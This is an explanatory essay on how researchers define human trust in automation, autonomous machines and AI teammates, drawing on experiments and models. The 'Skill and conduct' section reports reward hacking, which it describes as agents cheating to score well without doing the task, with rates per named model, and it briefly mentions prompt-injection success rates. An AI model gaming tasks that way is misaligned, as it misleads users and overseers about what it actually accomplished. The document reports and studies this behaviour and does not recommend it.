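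Benevolence is harder to carry over to machines because it seems to require motives. Dreslin and Baweja, in *Shoulda, Coulda, Woulda*, a 2023 paper from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, argue that computers lack benevolence and integrity because they have no emotions and no stake in the results of their work. That leaves ability and predictability as the grounds for trusting a machine teammate.

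Mayer and colleagues argued against putting so much weight on predictability. A boss who always punishes the person who brings bad news is predictable, so his staff will keep bad news from him. The same applies to machines. Suppose a robot guide always leads a soldier down the fastest road, whether or not there are mines on it. The robot is good at finding fast roads and she can predict what it will do, but she would be foolish to follow it because it gives her safety too little weight. That is at least close to saying that it lacks benevolence.

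*Trust Violations due to Error or Choice* (Kox, Hennekens and colleagues, 2025) defines benevolence as how far the trustee's intents, priorities and motivations seem to match the trustor's. This definition fits a robot, which can have priorities without caring about anyone because its designers can program it to put safety before speed. But it leaves out part of what Mayer and colleagues meant. Their mentor is attached to one particular employee and helps her when nobody requires it, whereas the robot might give every soldier's safety the same high weight. A soldier would then have good reason to follow the robot, though not because it had any special concern for her.

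It may also be unclear whose priorities these are, since a robot's choices reflect its developers' intentions, whereas a human colleague who seems benevolent is normally acting on their own motives. Kox and colleagues give the example of security robots patrolling car parks to deter thieves. A driver who feels the robot invades her privacy may mistrust the company that built it and the owner who installed it, even if the robot does its job perfectly.

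Integrity carries over to machines at least in part, because a trustor can find out what rules a machine follows, decide whether she accepts them, and check whether its actions match its statements. It is harder to say whether the machine holds those rules as principles or only executes them. Mayer and colleagues point out that employees who doubt a manager's integrity after a strange decision stop doubting it when they learn that the decision came from higher up. Mayer and colleagues also think that strong controls can prevent trust from developing, because good behaviour then looks like obedience. A machine whose designers had fixed its every response would be the extreme case, and its good conduct would be evidence of the designers' integrity.

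A machine with more freedom to choose gives the trustor more evidence for judging it. If it keeps to an acceptable principle in a situation its designers never considered, she learns something about it that she could not have learned from their instructions. This gives her a reason to use the word "integrity" that she would not have with a pump controller, though it doesn't settle whether the machine could betray her.

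Affect-based trust needs a bond, and McAllister assumes in the questionnaire that this bond is mutual. One question is whether both parties have made considerable emotional investments in the relationship. A person could honestly say she had grown fond of a robot, but she would have to guess or pretend to answer for the robot. Other questions are easier to transfer, such as whether a teammate would respond constructively if she told it about a problem. A researcher who only replaces "this person" with "this robot" will get a score that combines answers to both kinds of question. If Legood and colleagues are right that the questionnaire measures beliefs about a relationship, a machine could get a high score on the transferable questions even if neither the person nor the machine felt anything.

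### How people respond to errors by machines

In *Similarities and differences between human–human and human–automation trust* (2007), Poornima Madhavan and Douglas Wiegmann proposed that trust in people and trust in machines rest on different schemas, or sets of expectations. People expect other people to make mistakes, so they forgive those mistakes fairly easily. Many expect machines to be right every time, which researchers call the perfect automation schema, and a single error can destroy that expectation. So someone might trust a machine more than a colleague at first, but lose more trust in the machine after the same mistake.

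The best-known evidence came from Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues in 2015. As Dreslin and Baweja describe it, more than 2,000 people in five experiments predicted how well graduate students would perform or how US states ranked by number of airline passengers. They could follow either human forecasts or an algorithm's. The human forecasts had about 15% to 29% more error than the algorithm's for the students, and 90% to 97% more for the airline passengers. Participants tended to choose the human forecasts even after seeing the algorithm do better. Dietvorst's team called this "algorithm aversion", a tendency to distrust an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes.

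Dreslin and Baweja use this result to support a general claim that people trust machine teammates less than human ones after errors. But their search for experiments on how a teammate's error rate affects trust found only three that met their criteria, and the other two used only machine advisers. In one of those, 175 people compared images with help from an algorithm and sometimes accepted convincing but wrong advice even when the algorithm had performed poorly, which looks more like over-trust than aversion.

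If people are harsh on machines because they don't see them as people, making a machine seem more human should make them less harsh. *Almost human* (de Visser, Monfort and colleagues, 2016) tested this in three experiments. Participants received advice from a computer, an avatar or a human, and the advice gradually became less reliable. Trust fell more slowly when the adviser was more human-like, especially when participants were more uncertain. de Visser and colleagues called this slower loss "trust resilience". When the advisers also tried to repair trust in a human-like way, the differences between them largely disappeared. Trust resilience was not necessarily an advantage, because the advice was getting worse, and people who kept trusting the human-like adviser may have been less well calibrated than people who gave up on the computer.

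A later replication, *Trust Resilience in Pedagogical Agents*, found little evidence that trust in any of its four advisers was resilient. In the study, 60 people guessed the meanings of 96 foreign words with advice from a human, a robot, a smart speaker and a computer. The advisers' reliability fell from 100% to 67.5%, then to 50% and finally to zero. Trust fell at different rates for different advisers. Every participant worked with all four, so they may have compared the advisers in a way that people who meet only one would not.

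The difference between trust in people and in machines can also change with the circumstances. Pearson (2016) had 126 participants choose the safest route for a military convoy when a human and an automated tool gave conflicting advice. Participants trusted the tool less as their workload increased, and trusted the human more as they perceived more risk.

By 2023, researchers had found enough contrary results to cast doubt on the perfect automation schema. In *The (Im)perfect Automation Schema*, Rieger, Kugler and colleagues tried to resolve the conflict with a simulated medical X-ray task, presenting the support as coming from an AI, a human expert or a human novice. Separating the expert from the novice is a good idea because people may trust machines less than one but not the other, and they don't always forgive human colleagues.

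### Intentions, outcomes and a robot that chose the fast route

People may also judge machines by different moral standards. Kox and colleagues describe research on a hypothetical runaway trolley that will kill a group of people unless a human or robot diverts it towards a smaller group. Participants blamed humans for diverting the trolley and robots for not diverting it. César Hidalgo and colleagues concluded from similar experiments that people judge other people mainly by their intentions and machines mainly by results. If so, benevolence should matter less in a machine than in a person, because it concerns intentions.

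The 2025 experiment by Kox and colleagues allows a more direct test. Its 44 participants, mostly Dutch students, played scouts in a computer game, each following a partner that was supposed to detect explosives. For half of them the partner was a virtual soldier, and for the other half it was a virtual four-legged robot controlled by a hidden experimenter. During each mission, an explosion went off a few metres ahead without hurting the scout. The partner later either admitted that its sensor had been too weak to detect the explosive or said that it had chosen the quickest route because they were losing time. Participants did one mission with each explanation and rated the partner's ability, benevolence and integrity from 1 to 5.

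| Explanation | Quality | Before the explosion (human / robot) | After the explosion (human / robot) | After the explanation (human / robot) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error | Ability | 3.9 / 4.1 | 2.3 / 2.4 | 3.1 / 2.9 |
| Error | Benevolence | 3.9 / 3.7 | 3.1 / 3.2 | 3.8 / 3.8 |
| Error | Integrity | 3.9 / 3.9 | 3.0 / 3.0 | 3.8 / 3.8 |
| Choice | Ability | 4.1 / 4.3 | 2.4 / 2.3 | 2.8 / 2.9 |
| Choice | Benevolence | 4.0 / 4.1 | 3.1 / 3.3 | 2.7 / 2.7 |
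| Choice | Integrity | 4.0 / 4.2 | 3.1 / 3.1 | 3.3 / 3.1 |

The explosion was equally harmless in both cases, but the partner's explanation had a large effect on ratings of its benevolence. These ratings recovered when the partner admitted an error and fell further when it said it had chosen speed. The researchers found no significant differences between the robot and the human partner. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people judge machines only by results. Participants seem to have cared why the robot led them towards an explosive, and they rated its benevolence in particular lower when they learned that it had put the mission first.

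The experiment is weaker evidence that people judge robots and humans alike. With only 22 participants for each partner, it could easily have missed a modest difference. The human partner scored 2.71 out of 5 for human-likeness, compared with 2.20 for the robot. Participants who followed the soldier had met the person controlling him, but the experiment may still have compared ratings of two game characters.

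Other research did find a difference. *Differential biases in human-human versus human-robot interactions* used a trust game, in which a player decides how much to risk on a partner who may not repay the trust. People perceived human and robot partners differently in ability, benevolence and integrity. Kox and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which participants judged a robot more harshly than a human for failures of ability, but judged the human more harshly for failures of benevolence or integrity. This would make sense if people expected competence from robots and decency from humans. The newer results don't confirm that pattern, but the tasks differ so much that it is hard to say which result is the exception.

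### People treat computers socially

There is a good case for using the human definitions even if machines have no motives. In the 1990s, Clifford Nass and colleagues found that people applied social rules to desktop computers unprompted. In one experiment, people reviewed a computer more favorably when that computer asked for the review than when they gave it elsewhere. They were polite to the computer although they knew it had no feelings. On this view, a definition of trust describes the trustor's state of mind, which psychologists can study without deciding whether the machine has motives.

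Research on apologies suggests the same. Kox and Kerstholt studied how an artificial agent could regain trust after letting a person down. Trust recovered significantly only when the agent's apology expressed regret, and it recovered more when the agent also explained what had happened. The explanation gave people information they could use to predict the agent, whereas the regret did so only if they took it as a sign of what the agent would try to do next, as people do with each other.

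The social response may not be permanent, however. Evelien Heyselaar repeated the original research in 2023 and found that people no longer treated desktop computers as if they were human. Heyselaar suggested that the effect might apply only to new kinds of technology. Social responses to robots and conversational AI may fade in the same way, or they may last because these machines talk and act. Webb's doctoral thesis, *Interactions with Pseudo Sapiens*, used video-based methods and found that people may base their trust in an agent more on its performance than on human-like looks and behaviour. People also tended to see artificial agents as having minds similar to each other's but unlike those of humans. They may therefore apply only some of the rules they use for people.

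Questionnaires can't easily show which rules people are applying. Kox and colleagues adapted their benevolence questions from a scale about a legal advice website, which people had also been able to answer. Someone who agrees that a website "would act in my best interest" may mean that its advice is sound or that the firm behind it is honest, but she probably doesn't think the website wishes her well. The scout who rates a robot 2.7 for benevolence may likewise mean that it is cold, that its priorities are wrong or that the army programmed it badly.

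The choice between these meanings affects calibration. If benevolence means caring about the trustor, and machines care about nobody, then anyone who sees benevolence in a machine is mistaken. If it means giving the trustor's interests the right weight, engineers can test for it by giving the robot a choice between a fast road and a safe one. A scout who rated that robot's benevolence highly could then be right or wrong, as she could be about a human guide.

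## Trust in autonomy

A warehouse manager who says she trusts autonomy could mean that autonomous machines are generally dependable, that the autonomous carts in her warehouse are dependable, or that she is happy to let a machine decide where the stock goes. Researchers use "trust in autonomy" in all of these ways, and a person can hold any one of these views without the others.

### What people mean by the phrase

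McKnight, Carter and Clay (2009), in *Trust in Technology*, distinguish trust in technology generally from trust in a specific technology, such as Microsoft Excel. They call the general kind a propensity, meaning a tendency to be willing to depend on technology across many situations. It includes faith that technologies usually work and a "trusting stance", a policy of relying on a technology until there is a reason to stop. Trust in a specific technology combines beliefs about it with a willingness to depend on it.

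Research on human-autonomy teams also separates dispositional trust in autonomy from trust in a specific system. In *Modeling trust and its dynamics from physiological signals and embedded measures*, Rindfuss, Leary and colleagues (2025) assume that a specific system's qualities do not affect dispositional trust. Their 12 participants filled in surveys about themselves and then worked with four versions of a simulated system that searched satellite data for troop movements. Two versions were right 84% of the time and the other two 67%. On this account, a participant's disposition stayed the same throughout, while their trust in the system could change from one classification to the next. Similarly, a mechanic who thinks robots are overrated may still trust the robotic cart she has serviced for three years.

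Willingness to let a machine decide is different again. Abbass, Petraki and colleagues (2015), in *Trusted Autonomy and Cognitive Cyber Symbiosis*, hold that a machine becomes autonomous when someone delegates a task to it and leaves it to work out how to do the task. They model trust as a game in which the trustor gains G if the trustee does what she hoped, loses R if it lets her down, and gets nothing if she doesn't delegate. If she thinks the chance of a good result is p, delegating pays off on average when:

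p × G > (1 − p) × R, or p > R / (G + R)

Suppose the manager is 95% sure that a cart will store a load sensibly. If the load is cardboard, she would gain 1 from a good choice and lose 1 from a bad one, so she needs to be only 50% sure and lets the cart store it. If the load is a dangerous chemical, she would still gain 1 from a good choice but lose 99 from a bad one. She then needs to be 99% sure, so she stores it herself, even though she trusts the cart just as much.

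People also refuse to let machines make some decisions for reasons unrelated to the machines' chance of success. An officer may believe that a drone would pick targets more accurately than any pilot and still hold that no machine should choose whom to kill. Lyons and colleagues mention a survey about autonomous weapons in which most people thought robots should be able to refuse orders that break certain rules of engagement. Respondents were willing to give machines that one decision, but this is little evidence that they would trust any particular robot with it.

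The willingness can also exist without the trust. McKnight and colleagues describe "structural assurance", the belief that things will probably go well because of guarantees, contracts or support. A manager with a low opinion of her carts might still let them run the night shift because the supplier pays for any damage.

Of these meanings, only trust in a particular system has a specific machine as its trustee, so a definition most needs to capture that one. A person's general disposition to trust affects how much they trust a new machine at first, and their trust in a machine is one of several things that affect whether they let it decide.

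### From the autopilot to the wingman

McKnight and colleagues adapted the usual grounds for trusting a person to technology. Competence became functionality, which means the product has the features the user needs. Integrity became reliability, which means it keeps operating as its designers intended. Benevolence became helpfulness, and their example is a help menu. They also imagine an airline pilot deciding whether to hand the controls to a co-pilot or to the autopilot. The pilot considers whether the co-pilot is willing to take a turn and whether the autopilot can keep the plane on course.

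In Lyons and colleagues' example, a fighter pilot can easily check whether an autopilot operates as its designers intended, because its function is rigid and predictable. An autonomous drone can operate as intended and still leave him unsure what it will do, because its designers intended it to choose its own actions. Before flying with an autonomous wingman, he would want to know whether it understands the threats as he does and whether the two of them can communicate well enough when the situation changes.

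Lyons and colleagues believe that working closely with a wingman, unlike using an autopilot, would draw on social habits that evolved when humans foraged and fought in groups. They expect that a pilot who had no belief in the wingman's goodwill would waste the mission monitoring and second-guessing its actions.

The wingman has more freedom than the autopilot, but the pilot also has to cooperate with it closely, and either difference could explain his unease. Other examples from Lyons and colleagues help separate the two. Robots in a manufacturing cell have only moderate autonomy, but they and a worker depend on each other heavily because they constantly pass parts back and forth. A warehouse cart may choose its own goals and plan where to put the inventory while steering around people with whom it has no apparent social relationship. The cart is therefore a better example of autonomy by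 itself than the wingman, which is also a teammate.

The cart makes choices that nobody specified. An operator can compare a pump controller's output with the output it was supposed to produce, but nobody has written down the right shelf for every box on every day. The cart also directs itself, because it decides which job to do first as well as how to do it. A machine needs some of this freedom to save anyone work. The National Academies committee makes this point about "plays", routines that an operator calls much as a coach would. The machine needs some authority within the play, or the operator ends up directing every step.

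A cart that learns is also harder to judge by its record, because its behavior may have changed since last month. Even if it stops learning, its record can go out of date when conditions no longer match those it was trained in, which engineers call concept drift. For example, a cart that learned to store summer stock may do badly in December.

### Explicable, predictable and legible behaviour

Autonomous machines can also be hard to predict. Lyons and colleagues are particularly concerned with deep reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error and stores what it learns in a large neural network. Such programs can become extremely good at a task while doing things that look alien to people. One program playing Pac-Man ignored nearby food and moved towards a hostile ghost. In a game where a human and a program each fly a spaceship, some programs learned to spin as they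 flew. Observers couldn't make sense of the spinning, but it didn't stop a human partner from working with the programs.

Lyons and colleagues took three terms for such behaviour from *Explicability?* (Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2018). In that paper, behaviour is explicable if it is close to what an observer would expect the machine to do, given its goal. It is predictable if an observer who knows the goal can tell what the machine will do next. It is legible if it reveals to the observer which of several possible goals the machine is pursuing.

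A robot's behavior can be explicable without being predictable, or the reverse. If two routes to a door are equally short, a robot that takes either one is explicable, but nobody can predict which it will take. Chakraborti and colleagues also describe a robot that avoids the direct route because its arm sticks out and might hit a wall. An observer who doesn't know about the arm finds the detour inexplicable, though she may be able to predict the rest of it once the robot has set off.

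*A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2020) added the possibility that the observer doesn't understand the machine at all. In its example, a floor manager watches an office robot that she thinks is fetching either coffee or mail, though she allows that it may have broken down or be doing something she hasn't thought of. She updates the probability of each explanation as the robot moves. The explicability of the robot's behavior is the total probability she gives to the explanations she understands, and its legibility depends on the probability she gives to the robot's real goal.

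The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose she initially gives a 45% chance to coffee, 45% to mail and 10% to "something I don't understand", and the robot is really going for coffee. The middle column gives the chance of each opening move under each explanation, and the last column gives her beliefs after she sees that move.

| Opening move | Chance of the move (coffee / mail / don't understand) | Her belief afterwards (coffee / mail / don't understand) |
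|---|---|---|
| Down a corridor that leads to both | 50% / 50% / 5% | 49% / 49% / 1% |
| Straight towards the coffee | 45% / 1% / 5% | 96% / 2% / 2% |
| An odd detour that makes the mail unreachable | 1% / 0% / 5% | 47% / 0% / 53% |

The corridor is explicable but not legible, because she understands the robot but can't tell which errand it is on. If she were certain that the robot was fetching either coffee or mail, the detour would prove that it was fetching coffee. Because she allows for other explanations, she now thinks that something she doesn't understand is probably going on. People who work with a new autonomous machine are usually in her position, so they may mistake a move that its designers meant as a clear signal for a fault.

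There is some evidence that people trust machines more when they can follow what the machines are doing. In *Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy*, Dekarske, Kong and Joshi (2024) had 80 people search a hidden grid for unusual circles while an autonomous searcher moved over the same grid. In each trial, the searcher reported 20%, 50% or 100% of the unusual circles it found. It either swept back and forth like a lawnmower, moved at random, or went directly to each unusual circle, which looked much like random movement. In an earlier analysis, the researchers had found that people gave higher trust ratings to more capable searchers and to those with more legible strategies. In Chakraborti and colleagues' terms, these strategies are better described as "predictable", because everyone knew the searcher's goal. People may have given a highly capable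 searcher lower trust ratings because its route looked aimless.

None of the three terms describes whether the behaviour is good. The spinning spaceship was harmless even though it was inexplicable, and a cart that blocks the fire exit every afternoon is a hazard even though it is predictable. Understanding a machine's behaviour helps people judge it, but they also need a standard to judge it by.

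### Working alongside a responsive machine

Dekarske and colleagues distinguish trust while using an automatic system from trust while working alongside an autonomous one. A person can usually switch off a machine she is using, so taking back control is at least a clue that she trusts it less. People in the grid experiment had no such choice, because the searcher moved whether or not they trusted it. They had to decide how to do their own part, such as whether to search the area it had missed or recheck its count over the same ground. The researchers therefore asked people how much they trusted the searcher instead of inferring trust from reliance.

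Many people work near autonomous machines without directing them. A warehouse worker may share an aisle with an autonomous cart every day and never give it an instruction. Her trust shows in whether she turns her back on it. People also work beside machines that aren't autonomous, such as conveyor belts, but autonomous machines are harder to plan around.

In 2021, Erin Chiou and John Lee, who co-wrote the 2004 definition of trust in automation, proposed that researchers pay more attention to how machines respond to people. They call this "responsivity", which the National Academies committee quotes as "the degree to which the automation effectively adapts to the person and situation". A lot of earlier research had tried to improve trust by giving operators better information about the machine. Suppose the picker waves a cart away because a colleague is on a ladder. The cart could inform her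 by displaying why it needs the aisle, but a responsive cart would wait or go another way. The committee connects responsivity with "directability", each party's ability to influence what the other does.

Erin Chiou and Jessica Lee, in *Meaningful Control in Human-AI Systems*, have since tried to make responsivity measurable. They began with 15 issues that could affect an operator's trust and grouped them under five working criteria. The machine should have the resources for its task and report in good time when it lacks them. It should anticipate what its human partner needs, make the division of work clear and understand its surroundings. Finally, it should put shared goals first, even when these conflict with its partner's own. Chiou and Jessica Lee found support for all five criteria in earlier research, but they had not yet tested a finished instrument.

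Whether a cart meets the last criterion depends on whose goals count. If it makes the picker wait so that an urgent hospital order can leave on time, it is responsive to the warehouse's goals but gets in the way of hers. The manager and the picker could see the same behavior and reasonably come to trust the cart to different degrees.

Responsivity is also a quality of the machine, so it is better understood as a reason for trust than as a definition of trust. It is not unique to autonomous machines, because adaptive automation also responds to its operator, following a rule set in advance. But responsivity matters more when no such rule exists, because a cart in a situation nobody planned for can choose well only if it takes account of what people want at that moment.

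### A candidate definition

These ideas suggest a definition, which is a synthesis of the work above and not one that the field has adopted:

**Trust in autonomy is the expectation that a system will choose acceptably where its action was left to it.**

Defining trust as an "expectation" separates it from the willingness to let a machine decide, so the officer who opposes autonomous weapons can still trust the drone. It also makes trust closer to a belief than Lee and See's "attitude" does. Anyone who thinks feelings are part of trust could substitute "attitude" without changing the rest of the definition. As in other definitions, the trustor must have something at risk. "A system" means one particular system, so a general liking for technology doesn't count as trust.

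"Acceptably" sets a lower standard than "as I would have chosen". The manager may be surprised by where a cart puts a box and still have no objection. The word also makes trust relative to the trustor, because a choice the manager accepts may not be acceptable to the picker who has to lift the box down. "Left to it" limits the definition to actions that nobody decided in advance.

The warehouse cart is a useful test of the definition because it has autonomy but no social role. Suppose its designers gave it a fixed rule to stop whenever a person is within two metres, but let it decide where to put the stock. The picker's confidence that it will stop is trust in automation. Her confidence that it won't put the heaviest boxes on the top shelf is trust in autonomy, since no rule forbids this and the cart might save space by doing it. She can have either kind of trust without the other. The definition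 makes sense here even if she doesn't see the cart as a colleague or believe that it cares whether she gets hurt.

A software update is a harder test of the definition. The manager has watched her carts for a year and trusts them to choose sensible shelves. One night, without telling her, the supplier installs a new version that weighs speed against safety differently. The next morning she expects the same of the carts, so by the definition she still trusts them, even though most of her evidence concerns software that is no longer running.

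If the supplier had updated a pump controller, an engineer could test it on its specified tasks and largely restore the basis for trust. Testing also helps with the cart, but nobody can list all the situations in which it will have to choose. The manager can treat the updated cart as a new machine and watch it closely for a while. Or she can trust the supplier to release only versions that choose acceptably, which moves part of her trust from the cart to the company. The definition doesn't settle when a changed system stops being the same system, so anyone who measures trust across an update has to decide whether it is still the same system and report that decision.

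### Skill and conduct

Current AI agents can be good at tasks and still make unacceptable choices. An agent "reward hacks", or cheats, when it gets a good score without really doing the task. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched a public tracker that covers this and other hazards. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate, 0.8% across 25 scenarios. The rate was 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

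An agent that finds a loophole doesn't necessarily lack skill, since finding one may take a good deal of it. The person who set the task left a choice open by mistake, and the agent made that choice unacceptably. Someone who saw only the final scores would trust the agent more because it had cheated. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* similarly warns that cheating can make a model look more capable than it is and mislead users when success is hard to check. The institute's use of "cheating" doesn't necessarily imply an intent to deceive. The candidate definition doesn't require such an intent either, because it depends on whether the choice was acceptable, whatever the motive.

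Gray Swan thinks even low cheating rates matter because agents have many chances to cheat each day. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan's target as "very close to 0%". Given 100 chances in a day, at the tracker's rates, GPT-6.2 Astra would cheat slightly less than once and Gemini 3.8 Flash about 63 times.

These differences are so large that trust in AI agents as a class is a poor guide to any one agent. Knowing who developed an agent isn't enough either. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the best result, 2.3%, on another of the tracker's measures, which is how often attackers succeed by hiding malicious instructions in material that an AI reads. A person deciding whether to trust an agent's choices needs to know which agent it is and what kind of choice it will face.

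### Whether this is only automation with higher stakes

A sceptic could accept all these examples and still say that they describe trust in automation, because autonomy comes in degrees. Engineers grade it in several ways. Besides the ten-level scale of automation, Abbass and colleagues describe a seven-level scale of machine intelligence that runs from handcrafted algorithms that never adapt to creative extrapolation. They also describe "variable autonomy", in which software adjusts how much it does for itself. A drone with such software might count as automation in the morning and as autonomous by the afternoon, and it would be odd if that change turned its operator's trust into a different psychological state.

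The sceptic can add that, as Lyons and colleagues concede, whether a machine seems autonomous depends partly on the observer. An engineer who could trace every line of a cart's program might see calculations rather than choices. Lee and See's definition already allows for uncertainty, and operators can trust one function of a machine while doubting another. On this view, the picker simply has two expectations about one piece of automation, and people worry more about a wingman than an autopilot because they have more to lose.

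The claim about stakes is the easiest to answer, because stakes and autonomy vary independently. A nuclear reactor's automatic shutdown system has very high stakes and no freedom to choose, while a cart that decides where to put cardboard has some freedom and very little at stake. In the delegation formula, higher stakes mean the manager must be surer of the same thing before she delegates.

The two cases involve different kinds of uncertainty. An operator who wonders whether a pump controller will work knows what the correct output would be but is unsure whether she will get it. A manager who wonders where a cart will put an awkward load may not know what the right answer is, and two sensible managers could disagree about whether the result was acceptable. Lee and See's definition uses one word for both kinds of uncertainty. The candidate definition identifies the second, and it can do so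 even if machines vary in how much freedom they have to choose what to do. Many instructions narrow a machine's options without settling what it should do, so there will be borderline cases.

The study by Rindfuss and colleagues shows why the difference matters for measurement. They called their satellite program an autonomous system, gave participants Lee and See's definition of trust, and told them to rate their trust on the current task alone. This was reasonable for tracking trust from moment to moment. But the program labeled images as showing troops or not, and the instruction excluded any expectation about how it would act in a new kind of situation. By the candidate definition, the study mostly measured trust in automation.

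The point about the beholder is harder to answer completely. A machine's designers and operators decide what to leave open, and what they left open remains a fact even if an engineer can explain every calculation that followed. A picker can therefore be wrong about it, for example by thinking the cart chose to stop for her when it was following a rule. But if pickers generally can't tell which actions the designers specified, they may form one overall impression of the cart instead of the two separate expectations that the definition describes.

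An experiment could test whether pickers hold separate expectations about how the cart chooses shelves and when it stops. Researchers could tell them that the cart now puts saving space ahead of keeping heavy boxes low, but that its rule for stopping hasn't changed. If the expectations are separate, pickers' trust in its choice of shelves should fall before it moves any boxes, while their trust in its stopping should stay about the same. If both fell, the sceptic would have a good case that the difference lies in the machines and not in people's trust.

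## Trust in an autonomous teammate

The photographer and pilot on a drone team depend on each other, whereas a warehouse picker can work beside an autonomous cart without needing anything from it. The photographer can't take a usable picture until the pilot brings the aircraft to the right height and speed, and the pilot can't move on until the photographer confirms that the picture came out. If the pilot is autonomous, the photographer has to trust it to choose a sensible course, much as the warehouse manager trusts the cart to choose a sensible shelf. She also has to trust it to fly in a way that lets her do her job.

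### What a teammate role adds

The pilot and the photographer share a goal, but Lyons and colleagues point out that team members must also intend to support it. People sometimes leave most of the work to others, which psychologists call social loafing, even when they want the team to succeed. A machine isn't lazy, but the targets its designers gave it can still conflict with the team's. For example, a pilot program trained to save fuel might skip a second pass that the photographer needs.

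Team members are also interdependent. Sometimes they have to act at the same moment, as when a person and a robot push a heavy box together. Sometimes one has to hand a job to the other, as when a driverless car returns control to its passenger, and it is hard to do this safely and at the right time. McCarthy, Asiala and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the State of the Art for Training Human-AI Teams*, count a machine as an autonomous teammate only if it can act interdependently as well as independently. By this test, a program that could fly a plane well, but only alone, would be autonomous but not a teammate.

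Communication helps the members manage their dependence on each other, but its timing matters, and more of it isn't always better. Lyons and colleagues review research on human teams in fast-moving situations, where members of the best teams told each other what they intended to do and left out much of the rest. If the pilot announced every small correction to its course, the photographer might miss the one announcement she needed.

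Teammates also expect help they haven't asked for. The photographer may be too busy with the camera to ask whether cloud is coming, or may not know there is anything to ask about. Human teams whose members volunteer information generally perform better. *Can Machine Learning be a Good Teammate?* draws on the views of more than 1,100 technology users, who said that a good teammate helps when someone has too much to do. It suggests that machines could learn to match what each user wants from a teammate, but warns that users might then rely on them too much or misjudge what the machines can do.

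A machine can do its own job adequately and still be poor at volunteering help. Lyons and colleagues describe an experiment in which a program took one of the three roles in a simulated drone team. Teams with the program performed as well as teams of human novices, though worse than teams with an expert in one role. But the teams with the program volunteered less information, a difference that the performance scores alone would not have shown.

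### Teammate-likeness

*An integrative model of autonomous agent teammate-likeness* (2018), by Kevin Wynne and Joseph Lyons, tries to explain what makes people see a machine as a teammate. It defines teammate-likeness as the extent to which a person sees an autonomous partner as a teammate and not just a tool. Such a teammate can act on its own decisions and is "highly altruistic" and benevolent. It and its partner need each other, and it shows emotion, communicates well and stays in step with its partner. The drone team can illustrate the six dimensions in this definition.

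| Dimension | What the person perceives | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic capability | The machine can act on its own decisions and has the authority to do so | The pilot changes course to avoid a storm |
| Benevolent or altruistic intent | It means to help its partner | It offers the photographer a second pass |
| Task interdependence | The partners need each other to do the work | It waits for her to confirm each picture |
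| Relationship-building | It takes an interest in its partner beyond the task | It asks how her last mission went |
| Richness of communication | Its messages carry social and emotional cues as well as data | Its tone of voice tells her that a warning is urgent |
| Synchronized mental model | It understands the situation as its partner does and can anticipate her needs | It slows down before she asks because the target is small |

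Three studies tested the model. In the first, researchers asked workers about technologies they used and considered intelligent. About a third saw their technology as a teammate. The researchers asked them why, and asked the others what it would take for their technology to become one. Four coders independently sorted the written answers into themes. All six dimensions were prominent, and so was "humanness". It was unclear whether people meant humanness as an addition to the six dimensions or as a summary of them. The question also contrasted teammates with tools, so it may have missed people whose view lay in between.

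The next study turned the dimensions into a questionnaire. The researchers wrote 65 statements and tested them online on 232 American adults, who thought of the most advanced technology they regularly used and rated their agreement with the statements from 1 to 5. The researchers then dropped 16 statements that fitted poorly, leaving 49. Average scores were near the middle of the scale, which they took as a sign that people saw their technology as moderately teammate-like. But people may also choose the middle of the scale because they have no view on, for example, whether their technology is benevolent.

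People who rated their technology highly on one dimension tended to rate it highly on the others. The researchers judged the overlap small enough to treat the six dimensions as distinct. However, they analysed the statements for each dimension separately. This can show whether the statements about benevolence, for example, belong together, but not whether people's answers to all the statements, analysed together, would fall into six groups.

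The third study used written descriptions of a technology that was high or low on the six dimensions. Readers' ratings matched the descriptions, so the questionnaire can detect at least large, explicitly described differences. Interdependence, rich communication and a focus on the team were each uniquely related to readers' commitment to the technology. Lyons and colleagues don't list agency or benevolence among these, although both are central to most accounts of what a teammate needs. But the readers were imagining a technology, and people who work with one for months might care more about its intentions.

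Calling a machine a teammate does not necessarily make people see it as one. *What's in a Name?* (2026) reports three studies of such labels. In a survey of 751 employees who used AI at work, those who saw their AI as a teammate tended to credit it with more agency (planning and acting towards goals) and more conscious experience. In an experiment, 505 students read about an AI joining their team as either a "tool" or a "teammate". The "teammate" label led them to see more of a mind in the AI, and those who saw more of a mind in it tended to find it more useful. But once the researchers accounted for this effect, the label made the AI seem less useful and harder to interact with. Another experiment, with 485 students, compared "teammate" with "support" and found at most a small difference in how much agency the students saw in the AI.

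Teammate-likeness is also different from trust. The photographer may see the pilot as a full member of the team but a bad one, as she might see a selfish colleague. Or she may call it a tool and still count on it to warn her about cloud. Wynne and Lyons's definition makes the first case hard to describe, because a "highly altruistic" teammate is already a good one. It also complicates testing whether teammate-likeness leads to trust. If the questionnaires for both ask about benevolence, their scores will correlate partly because they share that question.

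### Trust in each dependency

Matthew Johnson and Jeffrey Bradshaw, who study how to design machines for joint work, start with what each member needs from the others. They think engineers can do little with general advice such as keeping humans "in the loop". An engineer can design for a specific need, such as the photographer's need for thirty seconds' warning before each target.

Some dependencies are required. The photographer can't get the aircraft to the right height herself, so the mission fails if the pilot doesn't do it. Others are opportunities, which would help the team but aren't essential. She can photograph a target without knowing that cloud is coming, but a warning would let her start with the targets that cloud will soon cover. Unrequested help is usually an opportunity of this kind, so a team can go without it for a long time before anyone notices.

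Johnson and Bradshaw treat trust as specific to each dependency. The photographer might trust the pilot to hold its height, doubt that it will warn her about cloud, and have no idea whether it would notice that she was overloaded. If she is asked whether she trusts the pilot, she has to combine these judgments into one answer. To manage any of the dependencies well, she needs to be able to see what the pilot is doing, predict what it will do next and influence it. She might be able to do all three for the pilot's height but none for its workload warnings.

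Mayer and colleagues would say that any question about trust should specify what the trustee is being trusted to do. In a team, a researcher also has to specify whom the trustee is doing it for, since the pilot could be very helpful to the photographer and useless to the navigator. The pilot depends on its teammates too. If it is never told whether a picture came out, it can't know whether to offer another pass, however well its designers prepared it to help.

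### How much the roles differ

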